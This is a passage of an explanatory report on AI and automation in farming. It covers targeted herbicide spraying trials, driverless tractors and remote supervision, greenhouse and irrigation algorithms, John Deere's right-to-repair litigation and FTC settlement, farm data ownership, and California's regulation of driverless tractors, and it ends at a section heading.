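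The Arkansas trial is better evidence because Avent and colleagues also counted the weeds. They used the same herbicides on every plot and added blue dye to the later sprays to see which weeds the machine had missed. At the highest sensitivity, weed density did not increase over the three years, and the cost of the sprays after emergence fell from $227 to $141 a hectare. They estimate that a $40,000 upgrade would pay for itself after 266 to 1,229 hectares. Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary that developed the system, helped fund the trial. Avent and colleagues also cite a Nebraska experiment in which See & Spray controlled 92% of waterhemp, a relative of pigweed, compared with 91% for broadcast spraying.

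The evidence that targeted spraying raises yields is weaker. John Deere says trials it commissioned in seven states found an average gain of two bushels of soybeans an acre. In the three-year Arkansas trial, the only clear yield gain over broadcast spraying came at the lowest sensitivity setting, which also let weeds multiply.

### A tractor with nobody in the cab

A driverless tractor has to cope with unexpected obstacles such as a calf, a parked truck or a fallen branch. The operator takes the tractor to the field and starts the job from a phone app. On the model that John Deere announced in January 2022, six pairs of cameras look in every direction, and the slight difference between the two pictures in each pair gives the distance to an object. A neural network classifies every pixel in about a tenth of a second, during which a tractor going 5 miles an hour moves less than a foot. If the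 network detects an obstacle, the tractor stops. The tractor also checks its position against a mapped boundary to stay in the right field.

The operator then gets a message and can look at pictures or live video from the tractor. If a dust cloud caused the stop, the operator can send the tractor on from the phone, but if a calf is in the way, somebody may have to go out and move it. TechRadar describes similar messages for machine faults and poor-quality work, and says the operator can also adjust settings such as speed remotely.

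In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a switch while the tractor is moving, because the tractor carries on unless someone intervenes, and a gate once it has stopped. This arrangement suits a field because a tractor, unlike an aircraft, can nearly always stop safely. Designers can therefore set a low threshold for obstacles and accept many false alarms, though each one takes up working time and a little of the operator's attention.

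The number of tractors one person can supervise depends largely on how often they stop. Suppose each tractor stops twice an hour and each stop takes the operator three minutes to handle. Ten tractors would fill the whole hour, and even with fewer, some would have to wait for attention. If each tractor stopped only once in five hours, ten would take six minutes an hour. These rates are invented because the TechRadar article gives no real ones. It also doesn't report how many obstacles the tractors miss, which matters more for safety because a tractor that fails to detect a calf doesn't alert the operator.

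### Greenhouses run from a distance

Closed-loop control is easier in a greenhouse, where the walls keep out much of the weather and a computer already operates the heating and vents. Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has tested its limits in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, where teams grow a crop remotely with their own algorithms. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first edition, in which five teams each grew cucumbers for four months in a 96-square-metre compartment.

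Sensors sent measurements to the teams, whose algorithms returned set points, the target values for heating, ventilation, screens, lighting, fogging, carbon dioxide, water and nutrients. The greenhouse computer then adjusted the equipment to reach those targets, and the cycle repeated with new measurements. Staff still tended the plants and picked the cucumbers by hand.

Growers ran another compartment in the usual way for comparison, and one of the five teams outperformed them. In the second edition, teams grew cherry tomatoes for six months, and the winner, Automatoes, made a higher net profit than the commercial growers. In later editions, which used lettuce and dwarf tomatoes, the algorithms had to work without people adjusting their decisions.

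A good algorithm can therefore match skilled growers in a well-equipped greenhouse, but most of the early attempts in the first contest did not. Each team had only one compartment, so small differences in profit could be luck. The teams included horticultural experts, so a good deal of human knowledge went into the algorithms. A greenhouse also responds within minutes when a vent opens, so the algorithms get much faster feedback than they would in a field.

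### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning is a way to train a system for decisions whose effects come late. The system tries actions, receives a cost or reward after each, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in which situation. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, writes the quantity that the policy should minimise as

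J(π) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × c(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 1 to T.

For irrigation, the state s_t could be today's soil moisture, growth stage and weather forecast, and the action a_t could be the amount of water to apply. The cost c could combine the price of the water with the value of any crop lost to drought. E is the average over possible weather, γ is a number up to 1 that makes later costs count for less when it is below 1, and T is the last day included in the total. Because the policy minimises total cost, it may call for watering today to avoid a crop loss in August that would cost more than the water.

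Researchers usually train these systems in crop simulators such as WOFOSTGym. A policy that does well there has learned how the simulated crop behaves. If the simulated soil drains faster than the real soil, the policy will water too much, and further training in the same simulator won't reveal the error.

Field results are scarcer and come from small trials. In *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023), Ding and Du let a trained system water six almond trees for 15 days. It used up to 9.52% less water than a common irrigation method, but the trial was far too short to show the effect on the nut harvest. *iGrow* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect from a pilot in real tomato greenhouses, where the system raised yield by 10.15% and net profit by 92.70% compared with expert growers. The profit figure applies to greenhouses,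 where equipment controls much more of the plants' growing conditions than it can in a field.

### Farm agents

Farmers have also begun to build agents on large language models. Windemuller, the Michigan dairy farmer, used to spend hours each morning on spreadsheets. Davut and Ozturhan (2026) report that a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model now does this work. The agents work out how much heat and humidity have reduced the cows' feed intake, assess the effect on the herd's performance and milk quality, and send him a daily summary. Davut and Ozturhan do not report how often the summaries are right, and Windemuller would have trouble noticing a wrong one if he has stopped looking at the spreadsheets.

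The same article describes Hiroki Tomiyasu, who grows broccoli, green onions and soybeans on about 100 hectares in Japan. With help from AI, he built a system that connects his fields, workers, pesticides, fertilisers, sensors and tasks. He also used AI to learn how GPS steering works instead of buying an expensive system. Building such tools used to require an engineer. A farmer who builds his own can change them when they don't suit the farm, but he may also be the only person who ever tests them.

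John Deere has been more cautious with language models than with tractors. Its free assistant, JD, launched on 16 November 2026 and answers questions about a farm's own records, such as how much diesel the farm has used for tillage over several years. G4Food's *John Deere lansează un asistent AI gratuit pentru fermieri* reports that the assistant cannot control machines or change their settings. More than 6,000 people used it in its first week of full availability, according to MarketBeat. Aurora, a similar assistant from the rival manufacturer AGCO, has about 570 users and can suggest changes in farming practice.

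The company lets a camera model open nozzles without approval but doesn't let its language model control the machines. This seems sensible, because a nozzle can only spray one place with a product the farmer has already chosen, while a general assistant with access to the machines could make many kinds of mistakes.

JD could mislead even as an adviser. It can look for links between fertiliser and yield in a farm's records, and G4Food notes that John Deere has published no figures on how accurate these analyses are. If a farmer has always put extra fertiliser on the poorest patches, the records will show lower yields where more fertiliser was used. An assistant that treats this pattern as cause and effect will recommend cutting back where the crop needs fertiliser most. To settle the question, someone would have to plant a trial strip with a different rate.

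### What the objective leaves out

Critics worry more about the goals these machines are given than about whether the machines reach them. A system that maximises yield or profit may damage soil, water or wildlife because its calculations leave them out, and a supervisor who watches the same figures will not notice the damage.

In the Arkansas trial, for example, the lowest sensitivity setting produced the highest yield, 4,480 kg of soybeans a hectare compared with 4,350 at the highest sensitivity and 4,220 with broadcast spraying. It was also the cheapest, at $119 a hectare for the sprays after emergence. A system rewarded for high yield or low cost would have chosen that setting. But weed density on those plots rose from 867 plants a hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third.

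Those weeds also left seed in the soil. After three years, the number of pigweed seedlings sprouting from soil samples had risen by 2,246 per square metre at the lowest setting, 1,077 at the highest and 783 with broadcast spraying. Lovett (2025), in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, reports the university's estimate that Arkansas farmers could save between $1.6 million and $48 million a year on herbicide, but that improper use of the technology could cost them more than $60 million a year in extra spraying or faster herbicide resistance.

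Measuring success by the amount of herbicide saved doesn't solve the problem. Avent and colleagues calculate that both settings would earn the same two points under the US Environmental Protection Agency's scheme for protecting endangered species from herbicides. Equal scores are reasonable for a scheme that deals with where the chemicals go, but they give a farmer no reason to avoid the setting that fills the soil with weed seed.

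Supporters of autonomy reply that the missing harms can go into the objective. For the sprayer, a designer could add a charge for each weed that survives:

total cost = cost of spraying + charge × surviving weeds.

Avent and colleagues counted an average of 1,380 pigweeds a hectare still able to set seed at harvest after the lowest setting and 343 after the highest. (The journal paper gives higher counts than the team's factsheet, but the lowest setting does far worse in both.) The lowest setting saved $22.32 more a hectare but left 1,037 more pigweeds, so a charge of just over two cents for each surviving pigweed would make the highest setting cheaper. The charge would have to be larger if the objective also counted the extra yield.

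Two cents is a low price for a plant that can leave thousands of seeds, so the reply works well for weeds, but it works less well for harms that are hard to count. The sprayer's cameras can detect a surviving pigweed, but they can't measure nitrate in a stream or the insects that lose their food when a field has no weeds. Someone also has to set the price, and a tenant with a one-year lease may set it lower than the landowner would.

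A fixed limit, such as a cap on nitrogen or a riverside strip that the sprayer may never treat, needs no price and holds whatever the crop is worth, whereas a high soybean price can outweigh a charge. Büyüktahtakın warns that standard reinforcement learning does not naturally enforce such limits, so designers have to add them. Ding and Du did this for their almond trees by predicting the soil moisture that would result from each decision. If the prediction fell outside the safe range, the system took a more conservative action.

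Limits of this kind depend on a measurement or a good prediction, and their effect can change even if nobody adjusts them. John Deere updated the detection model during the Arkansas trial, as it did for commercial sprayers. A farmer who keeps last year's sensitivity setting may therefore get a different amount of spraying, and would find out only by counting the weeds left in the field.

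## The view that farmers and communities should hold the controls

A farmer who watches every pass of a sprayer still has little say over it if the manufacturer can change the weed model, keep the field records and decide who may repair the machine. People who hold this view care more about who owns the software and data than about who approves each decision. They include right-to-repair campaigners, who want owners to have the tools and manuals for their machines, and food-sovereignty groups such as La Via Campesina, which want the people who grow food to decide how to grow it. Advocates of Indigenous data rights make a similar argument about records of land and wildlife.

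Some machines can also be switched off remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and that someone had locked it remotely by the time it reached Chechnya. A farmer might reasonably ask who else can lock a tractor, and on what grounds, though few people would object to its use in this case.

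### The John Deere repair dispute

Small computers called electronic control units run much of a modern tractor or combine. To repair the machine, a technician often needs software that reads fault codes, runs tests, calibrates the equipment and reprograms the control units to accept a new part. John Deere's program for this is Service ADVISOR, and for years only its authorised dealers had the full version.

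Jared Wilson, who grows maize and soybeans in Missouri, describes how this affected him in Wilson Farms' *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026), a court filing. His combine broke down in November 2022. A dealer's technician first blamed a sensor and then a control unit, but the fault was in an exhaust valve. The dealer had the valve in stock, but Wilson could not fit it himself because the control unit needed reprogramming to accept it. During the four days he waited, ripe soybean pods split in the dry weather, and he lost nearly $30,000 worth of crop.

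The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued John Deere in January 2025 together with Illinois and Minnesota, and three more states joined later. The complaint alleged that John Deere held a monopoly over repairs that require the full tool, which let dealers charge more, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues Deere & Company to protect farmers* (2025). Dealers also nearly always fitted John Deere's own parts, adding to the company's profit. 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly* reports that farmers could buy a weaker program, Customer Service ADVISOR, for $3,160 a year, but the law firm Paul Weiss notes that this program could not reprogram control units.

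John Deere maintains that its practices are lawful. It argued that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers carry them out. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025 because the test is whether a company has the power to control prices or exclude competitors. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. That August the company replaced the weaker program with Operations Center PRO Service, which can reprogram control units. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the service had about a thousand daily users a year later.

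### The $99 million settlement

Farmers had already filed their own lawsuits in 2022. In April 2026 John Deere agreed to settle them for $99 million and to provide repair tools for ten years. The agreement covers more than 200,000 farmers who had paid dealers for repairs since January 2018. In *Deere & Company Reaches Settlement in Repair Services Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the company stresses that there was no finding of wrongdoing and says it is committed to giving customers access to repair resources.

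The farmers' lawyers and the settlement's critics disagree about how good the deal is. *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (Neeley, 2026) reports the lawyers' calculation, which starts from an economist's estimate of how much dealers overcharged. Wilson, a named plaintiff, triples that estimate because US law triples the damages when plaintiffs win an antitrust case. He also deducts fees and costs from the fund.

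| | Farmers' lawyers | Wilson Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Money counted | The whole fund, just over $100 million with interest | $48 million to $79 million |
| Damages counted | $190 million to $387.3 million | $570 million to $1.162 billion |
| Share recovered | 26% to 53% | 4.1% to 13.9% |

Wilson's percentages are based on the farmers winning at trial, which was uncertain. The lawyers' percentages include money that farmers will not receive. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) puts legal fees at up to $45 million and litigation expenses at up to $6 million. If the lawyers receive all of that, about $48 million remains, which is 12% to 25% of the estimated overcharge before tripling.

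Wilson calculates an average payment of $240 to $395, and the repair campaigner Willie Cade uses the upper figure in 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Both assume that about 200,000 farmers will file claims, and if only half did, the average would double.

A better criticism is that the payments depend only on the hours that dealers' technicians worked, so they don't cover Wilson's lost soybeans or inflated prices for parts. Yet farmers who stay in the settlement give up their claims over parts as well as labour, even if they never apply for a payment. Wilson also says that the dealer invoices he has seen don't list hours, which leaves farmers dependent on records held by John Deere and its dealers.

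The settlement still needs final approval. Wilson asked the court to suspend the deadlines after checking the records of 13 farms, including his own (Martin, 2026, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*). Wilson alleges that invoices were missing or duplicated, and that some repairs were credited to farmers who had already sold the machine. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December 2026, the last day for farmers to opt out. A hearing on whether the whole settlement is fair will follow in January (Johnson, 2026, *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out*).

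### The FTC's settlement

In July 2026 the FTC and the five states reached a separate agreement with John Deere. It pays farmers nothing but gives them stronger rights to repair. The parties filed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, and it lasts ten years from the day the judge signs it. John Deere agreed to comply in the meantime, without admitting the allegations.

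John Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. These tools must let them clear fault codes, reprogram control units, and reset electronic locks that prevent a repair. The company has until 31 December 2026 to provide some functions, including repairs without an internet connection. It must set prices on "fair and reasonable terms", which take account of what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. It must also tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

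John Deere must report to the FTC every 60 days until all the tools are available, then once a year. If it breaks the order, the court can hold it in contempt and extend the term. Cade, who called the farmers' settlement "bad", said this one "gives farmers real hope". In Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*, John Deere executive Denver Caldwell says the agreement supports the company's commitment to customers while preserving its ability to support "equipment safety and innovation".

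The rule for future tools may leave a gap. John Deere must share a new tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that by then a tool is past the pilot stage. The farmers' settlement has a similar rule, and Wilson objects that a tool for a regional crop may never reach half the dealers. A dealer in Minnesota, for example, has little use for a cotton picker. The FTC order partly guards against this by also covering anything "reasonably necessary" for repair, but a court might have to decide which rule applies.

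Neither settlement gives farmers control of the models. The FTC order defines a repair as returning a machine to its factory specifications and leaves John Deere's intellectual property with the company. A farmer can reinstall the sprayer's software but has no right to see the photographs used to train its weed detector, retrain the detector on local weeds or keep last year's version. The order's list of repair functions mentions AI only once, for searching manuals.

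### Who may use the data

Farm machines also collect data on yields, soil and spraying, and contracts determine what suppliers may do with it. A contract can call the farmer the owner of the data and still allow the company almost any use. The PRO Service licence, as Wilson Farms quotes it, gives John Deere a "perpetual, worldwide, transferable license" to use any data customers submit for any purpose. The company may also combine that data with other farmers' data and offer the result to third parties. A farmer who switches to another brand can't withdraw the data from models already trained on it.

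Some legislators have started to change this. Wilson Farms cites an April 2026 Nebraska law that makes farmers the sole owners of their data and requires companies to get written consent before using it.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected machines access to their data rather than ownership of it. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected machine can obtain the data it generates free of charge, and can have the manufacturer send it to another company. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data itself. Machines that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make the data easy to access.

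A dairy farmer could therefore have a milking robot's measurements sent to an independent adviser. The right covers raw and lightly processed data, so it doesn't cover the model the robot uses to estimate which cows have mastitis, and it probably doesn't cover the estimates either. Manufacturers can also demand protection for trade secrets, and nobody may use the data to build a competing machine.

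Voluntary codes offer farmers more than most contracts but are harder to enforce. In 2014, American farm groups and companies agreed on principles under which farmers own the information from their farms and companies ask for consent to use it. Under a European code from 2018, contracts should state clearly what a company collects and why. A company that ignores such a code mainly risks its reputation, unless its contracts contain the same promise. The repair dispute also gives campaigners reason to distrust voluntary agreements, because the FTC alleged that John Deere had used one with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a large farmers' organisation, to hold off state repair laws.

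### Bargaining together

A single farmer has little power to negotiate a software licence, but several hundred farmers together might have enough. In a data cooperative, members pool copies of their records and elect a board to decide who may use them. Suppose 400 wheat growers pool their soil tests, nitrogen rates and yields, and a software company wants to train a fertiliser model on them. The board could license the data for that purpose only, forbid resale, and require the company to test the model on members' farms and report the errors. Members might receive a share of the fee or a cheaper product.

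The Dutch cooperative JoinData already gives farmers some of this control by letting them grant and withdraw permission for particular uses of their data. Withdrawing permission stops future sharing, but removing one farm's influence from a trained model is much harder. A cooperative also has less bargaining power against a company that already has plenty of data. John Deere, whose targeted sprayers covered about 12 million acres in 2026, could probably do without data from 400 wheat growers.

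### One fault on many farms

Asaf Tzachor and colleagues recommended data cooperatives in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (2022), which describes three groups of risks that could arise when many farms rely on the same systems. Data may be unreliable or irrelevant to the farms where people use it, especially small farms in poor countries. Models that maximise yield may damage ecosystems and rural communities. An accident or cyberattack could reach many farms at once if they share a platform.

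The third risk differs most from the others because local supervision does little to prevent it. A farmer who chooses a poor sprayer setting harms mainly one farm. A faulty update to the machines that treat a tenth of those 12 million acres could leave weeds on 1.2 million acres before anyone inspected the fields.

Later events make the warning plausible, though none is a clear case of a large-scale farm AI failure. In May 2022 a ransomware attack disrupted AGCO's factories during the planting season. Two years later a solar storm disturbed satellite positioning, and some American farmers had to stop planting because their tractors could no longer steer accurately. Those farmers needed another way to steer, and owning the software wouldn't have provided one.

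Local control reduces this risk only if it leads farms to use different software or gives them a working fallback. Ten thousand farms that run the same free program share its faults, and some will be slow to install security fixes. The FTC order's requirement for offline repairs may improve resilience more than a change of ownership would, since it lets mechanics repair equipment when John Deere's servers are down.

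### Who gains

Farmers depend on a supplier partly because there are so few. In their lawsuit, the farmers alleged that John Deere controls about 55% of the American market for large tractors and 63% for combines. Switching brands can also mean losing the use of years of field records because, the farmers alleged, Deere's data system does not work with other manufacturers' equipment.

Large farms are more likely to have the technology. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large crop farms used automatic steering in 2023, compared with 52% of midsize ones. Fixed costs explain part of the difference. The sprayer upgrade in the Arkansas trial pays for itself after covering 266 to 1,229 hectares. A farm of the average American size, about 190 hectares, would need between one and a half and six and a half seasons to cover that area, even if it grew only soybeans. Wilson's farm, at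 about 1,250 hectares, could cover it in one.

Repair rights do little to narrow this gap because they help people who already own the machines. Sharing a sprayer or hiring a contractor would help smaller farms more, and a cooperative could organise either.

### Indigenous authority over ecological data

Individual consent is not enough when data concern a whole community. A drone map can reveal a sacred site or the location of a rare plant, and the person who agreed to the flight may have had no right to share that knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to address this problem. The principles give Indigenous peoples a say in how others collect and use data about their lands. Ammar and colleagues also recommend this for applied ecology.

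A project in Kakadu National Park in northern Australia shows how this can work. Para grass, which settlers introduced as cattle fodder, had spread through wetlands where magpie geese feed. Bininj Traditional Owners and Indigenous rangers monitored the wetlands with CSIRO, the national science agency, and Microsoft. Rangers flew drones, and a model searched the hours of footage for para grass and geese so that people did not have to. The Traditional Owners decided where the drones could fly and which signs of healthy country to look for, and rangers used the results to plan how to manage the weed.

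The community controlled the questions and what happened on the land. It had less control over the technology because the system ran on Microsoft's cloud service, and a change in price or terms could have affected the monitoring. The return of the geese to treated wetlands is evidence that removing the grass worked, but it doesn't show whether community control made the model more accurate. Most supporters would say that accuracy is not the main reason for community control.

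### What suppliers say they need

Weed detectors often fail on unfamiliar fields, so a reliable model needs pictures from many farms, soils and seasons. If every farmer withheld data or negotiated separate terms, the models would probably get worse for everyone, and small farms with unusual crops might suffer most. This gives manufacturers a good argument for pooling data, but it doesn't establish that they should own the pool. A cooperative could supply the same pictures under conditions its members had approved.

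The argument for locking some functions is stronger. A driverless tractor has to stop for a child or a calf, and an owner tired of false alarms might raise the obstacle threshold. People who never agreed to the change would bear much of the risk. A manufacturer also can't test every version that owners might create, which makes it harder to decide who should pay after an accident.

Those reasons justify locking the obstacle detector, but not preventing a farmer from fitting an exhaust valve. The FTC order makes roughly this distinction, since it opens the tools for restoring a machine to its factory condition but doesn't give anyone a right to redesign it. The weed detector falls between the two. Retraining it on local weeds would endanger few people directly, but a bad version could spray the crop or let resistant pigweed spread to neighbouring farms. A manufacturer could let owners load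 their own weed model while keeping the obstacle detector locked, if it had built the two as separate programs.

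## The view that public authorities should set the limits

When a farmer lets a machine act by itself, neighbours, farm workers, livestock and wildlife bear risks they did not choose. Supporters of this view, including trade unions, workplace-safety officials and some animal-welfare scientists, conclude that neither the farmer nor the person watching the machine should alone decide how much supervision is enough.

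Supporters of public limits also worry about competition. Christina Shupe, then executive officer of the board that writes California's workplace safety rules, spoke at a robotics conference in 2023. According to the farm-news service Agri-Pulse, she argued that quality control tends to drop as competitive pressure rises, and told one tractor maker that "there are good actors and bad actors". A legal minimum keeps careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Shupe favoured judging new farm machines case by case, much as her agency approves every new device used in elevators.

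### An operator at the controls

California has required an operator at the controls of a moving farm tractor since about 1960. The present wording, section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety code, dates from 1977 and requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traces the rule's history for Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces it, and notes that federal law has no such requirement. Agri-Pulse reports that the rule aimed to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines. The rule covers only agriculture, so similar machines already run without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides.

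The rule has a narrow exception for furrow-guided machines. The operator may walk alongside, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of the route and any workers nearby. The machine may go no faster than two miles an hour. A separate provision lets an operator ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if there are controls within reach, but neither provision allows anyone to supervise a tractor from a phone.

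In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow tractors with no one aboard. The Board, whose seven members are appointed by the governor, refused in May 2019 after Cal/OSHA advised that there was very little data on the safety of such machines.

### The Monarch trial

Cal/OSHA then tried to collect data. In August 2021, after 19 months of negotiation, it gave Monarch Tractor, a Californian company with a 40-horsepower electric tractor, a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule under set conditions. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards for up to five years.

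The trial had three stages. In the first, a trained operator rode on the tractor for at least 500 hours. In the second, for another 500 hours, the operator could get off but had to stay on site and check live video after every alert and at least twice an hour. In the third, the operator still had to monitor the video from the site, and Monarch had to send Cal/OSHA safety data every six months. A single close call, in which someone had to move quickly out of the tractor's way, would have kept the trial from advancing to the next stage.

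The tractor had to sound a warning when it detected a person 16 to 33 feet ahead, start braking between 16 and 7 feet, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet. At its top permitted speed of 3.1 miles an hour, it would cross the nine-foot braking zone in about two seconds. Workers also bore some of the responsibility for safety, since they had to wear reflective vests and could not wear headphones or nap in the field.

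By April 2022 Monarch had reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. The detection count leaves out anyone the cameras missed, so it doesn't measure the system's sensitivity. When Cal/OSHA staff visited that February, they found no workers in the test field, although the trial was meant to show whether the tractor could avoid workers. Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later replied that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when workers would not be there. He also said that Cal/OSHA had barred workers from coming within 16 feet, according to Agri-Pulse. The 2021 terms contain no such ban, though Cal/OSHA may have added one later.

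In December 2021, before the trial had ended, Monarch petitioned the Board to allow driverless tractors across the state under similar conditions. Berg recommended refusal because the dataset was too small. As a compromise, the Board's staff proposed an advisory committee to discuss how reliably a machine must detect people, how to stop it in an emergency and how to supervise it. In June 2022 the Board rejected the petition by four votes to three, Precision Farming Dealer reports, and did not set up the committee. The Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* calls new rules "premature" until the trial is complete.

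### What unions and growers fear

Labour representatives doubted the trial's clean record because neither vineyard had a union. David Harrison, a Board member and construction-union executive, said that workers on such farms "are the least inclined to stand up and speak" about a serious hazard, Agri-Pulse reports. Many close calls enter the record only if somebody reports them. The variance let Cal/OSHA interview workers in private, but workers who fear for their jobs may not trust that either.

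Farmworker advocates also expect the equipment to fail in ordinary farm conditions. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation warned that dust or mud could cover a camera and branches could damage it. In 2024, Berg told the Board that robots would set the pace of work and force people to work faster, with more heat illness and strain injuries (Agri-Pulse). Better cameras would not solve that problem, because walking behind a tractor can exhaust a crew even if the tractor never hits anyone.

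Growers point out that the driver is a worker too, who can die in a rollover or breathe in pesticide and diesel exhaust. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argues that taking the operator off the machine eliminates the hazard. Michael Miiller, who represents the state's winegrape growers, says that a driver on a self-driving tractor creates more chances for human error. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, says his staff love the equipment because it makes their jobs easier.

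The two sides also disagree about jobs. At a hearing in March 2023, Board members spent so long on possible job losses that Igino Cafiero, the founder of a tractor-automation company, asked to return to the topic of safety. Hernan Hernandez, a former farmworker who runs the California Farmworker Foundation, said there that workers care about safety but that many also want the better-paid jobs new machines could bring. Job losses are serious, but a workplace-safety board has few ways to address them.

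### Empty fields and a committee

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA said in a memo that farms could use driverless vehicles if no workers were in the zone of danger. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that the agency allows this because a field with no employees in it is not a place of employment and so falls outside its jurisdiction. The newspaper notes that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading. In her county, six robots that weigh about 900 pounds each treat mildew with ultraviolet light at night across 200 acres of organic vines. A person in the field still controls them.

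Debra Lee, the head of Cal/OSHA, wanted any wider permission to begin with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that go no faster than two miles an hour. The mildew robots would have been too heavy, and Monarch's tractor has twice the power of the proposed limit. Joseph Alioto, the Board's new chair, objected that the advisory committee could achieve little if so few machines qualified. In November 2024 the Board set up the committee and let it choose where to start.

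Its members came from growers, manufacturers, unions, state agencies and universities. They met three times in 2025, and the staff then drew up four options. The last column of the table lists the evidence each option would likely produce.

| Option | What it would mean | Likely evidence about machines near workers |
|---|---|---|
| Light machines only | Only light, slow, low-powered machines could work around people | Some, but none about full-size tractors |
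| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests | How often the person had to step in |
| Approval of each machine | Cal/OSHA would review a machine before commercial use, and companies would report accidents and near misses | Records from normal farm work |
| No new rule | Companies would go on applying for individual variances | Whatever each variance required |

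Industry groups disliked the first three. Miiller feared that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and the investor Connie Bowen said young companies, which raise money on 18-month timelines, would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Rob Carrion, who represents an operating engineers' union, said more information on accidents and near misses would lead to better decisions.

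The Cal/OSHA Standards Board considered the options on 20 November 2025. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) says that the Board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution. But the Board's agenda listed the item among its reports, and Alioto called the document purely informational, so the item may not have been up for a vote.

The day before, Monarch had filed notices laying off 97 workers at two sites in Livermore. Its variance was due to expire in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. At the end of that month, the Board had still not given formal notice of a new rule, and the staff's latest draft options were not public. The state legislature's 2026 session also ended without resolving the matter, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026). The Cal/OSHA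 Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* then announced an online stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026. The notice lists the code sections under discussion as "TBD".

### Data that the rule keeps out of reach

Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian workplaces and that it "cannot be collected under existing law". The Board won't let driverless tractors work near people without evidence that this is safe, but the most direct evidence comes from letting them do so. John Shutske, a farm-safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called this problem "Chicken & egg" in his slides for the committee. Farms can now log many hours in empty fields, but those hours provide little evidence of whether a tractor will stop for someone kneeling behind a vine.

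The ways around the problem are more limited than the Board implied, but less limited than Miiller suggests. One is an experimental variance, but only Monarch has obtained one, and Lee dismissed the results because no workers were in the fields. Another is to have an operator sit at the controls while the tractor drives itself, which appears to satisfy the 1977 rule without a variance. The operator could record every time they had to brake for a crew member. This would be an expensive way to collect data, because the grower would have to pay for both the operator and the automation.

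Even a much better trial could not have settled the question by counting deaths. A Cal/OSHA engineer told the 2023 hearing that tractors had caused 14 deaths from 2017 to 2022, or about 2.3 a year. Suppose that California's tractors run for 10 million hours a year, a figure invented for illustration. That gives one death for every 4.3 million hours. If a machine causes r deaths an hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

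P(no deaths) = e^(−rn),

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. To show with 95% confidence that driverless tractors are no deadlier than ordinary ones, they would have to run for about 13 million hours without a death. Three tractors working 2,000 hours a year each would need more than 2,000 years.

By the same formula, Monarch's 590 hours without an injury could prove little, since they are compatible with a rate as high as one injury every 200 hours. AEM told the hearing that driverless machines had worked 350,000 safe hours in more than 40 countries. This is far better evidence, but the total is still less than 3% of 13 million hours, and it does not show how much of that time the machines spent near people.

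Close calls and failed detections are more useful data than deaths because they happen more often. Shutske wants manufacturers to record what a machine's sensors detect and how it responds, since a count of accident-free hours doesn't show how the machine avoided accidents. Test dummies can also help, although Cal/OSHA staff criticised Monarch for using one. If a tractor stops for a dummy in all 1,000 trials, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3% for a dummy of that shape in that light. But a dummy doesn't step out suddenly from between two rows, so passing these tests is a reason to allow supervised trials with people rather than skip them.

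Data from other states might also be enough, if people trusted it. Sabanto, which automates tractors, offered records from Illinois, Iowa, Florida and Texas. Shupe and labour representatives replied that California's crops differ too much from those of the Midwest, where crews seldom walk beside machines as they do in California's lettuce and broccoli fields. Board member Laura Stock said she would trust the data only if unions were involved. According to Agri-Pulse, Shutske told the committee at its first meeting that trust mattered more than where the data came from. A trial on a unionised farm, with union observers, would meet Stock's condition better than more data from Iowa.

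### The dangers of keeping the driver

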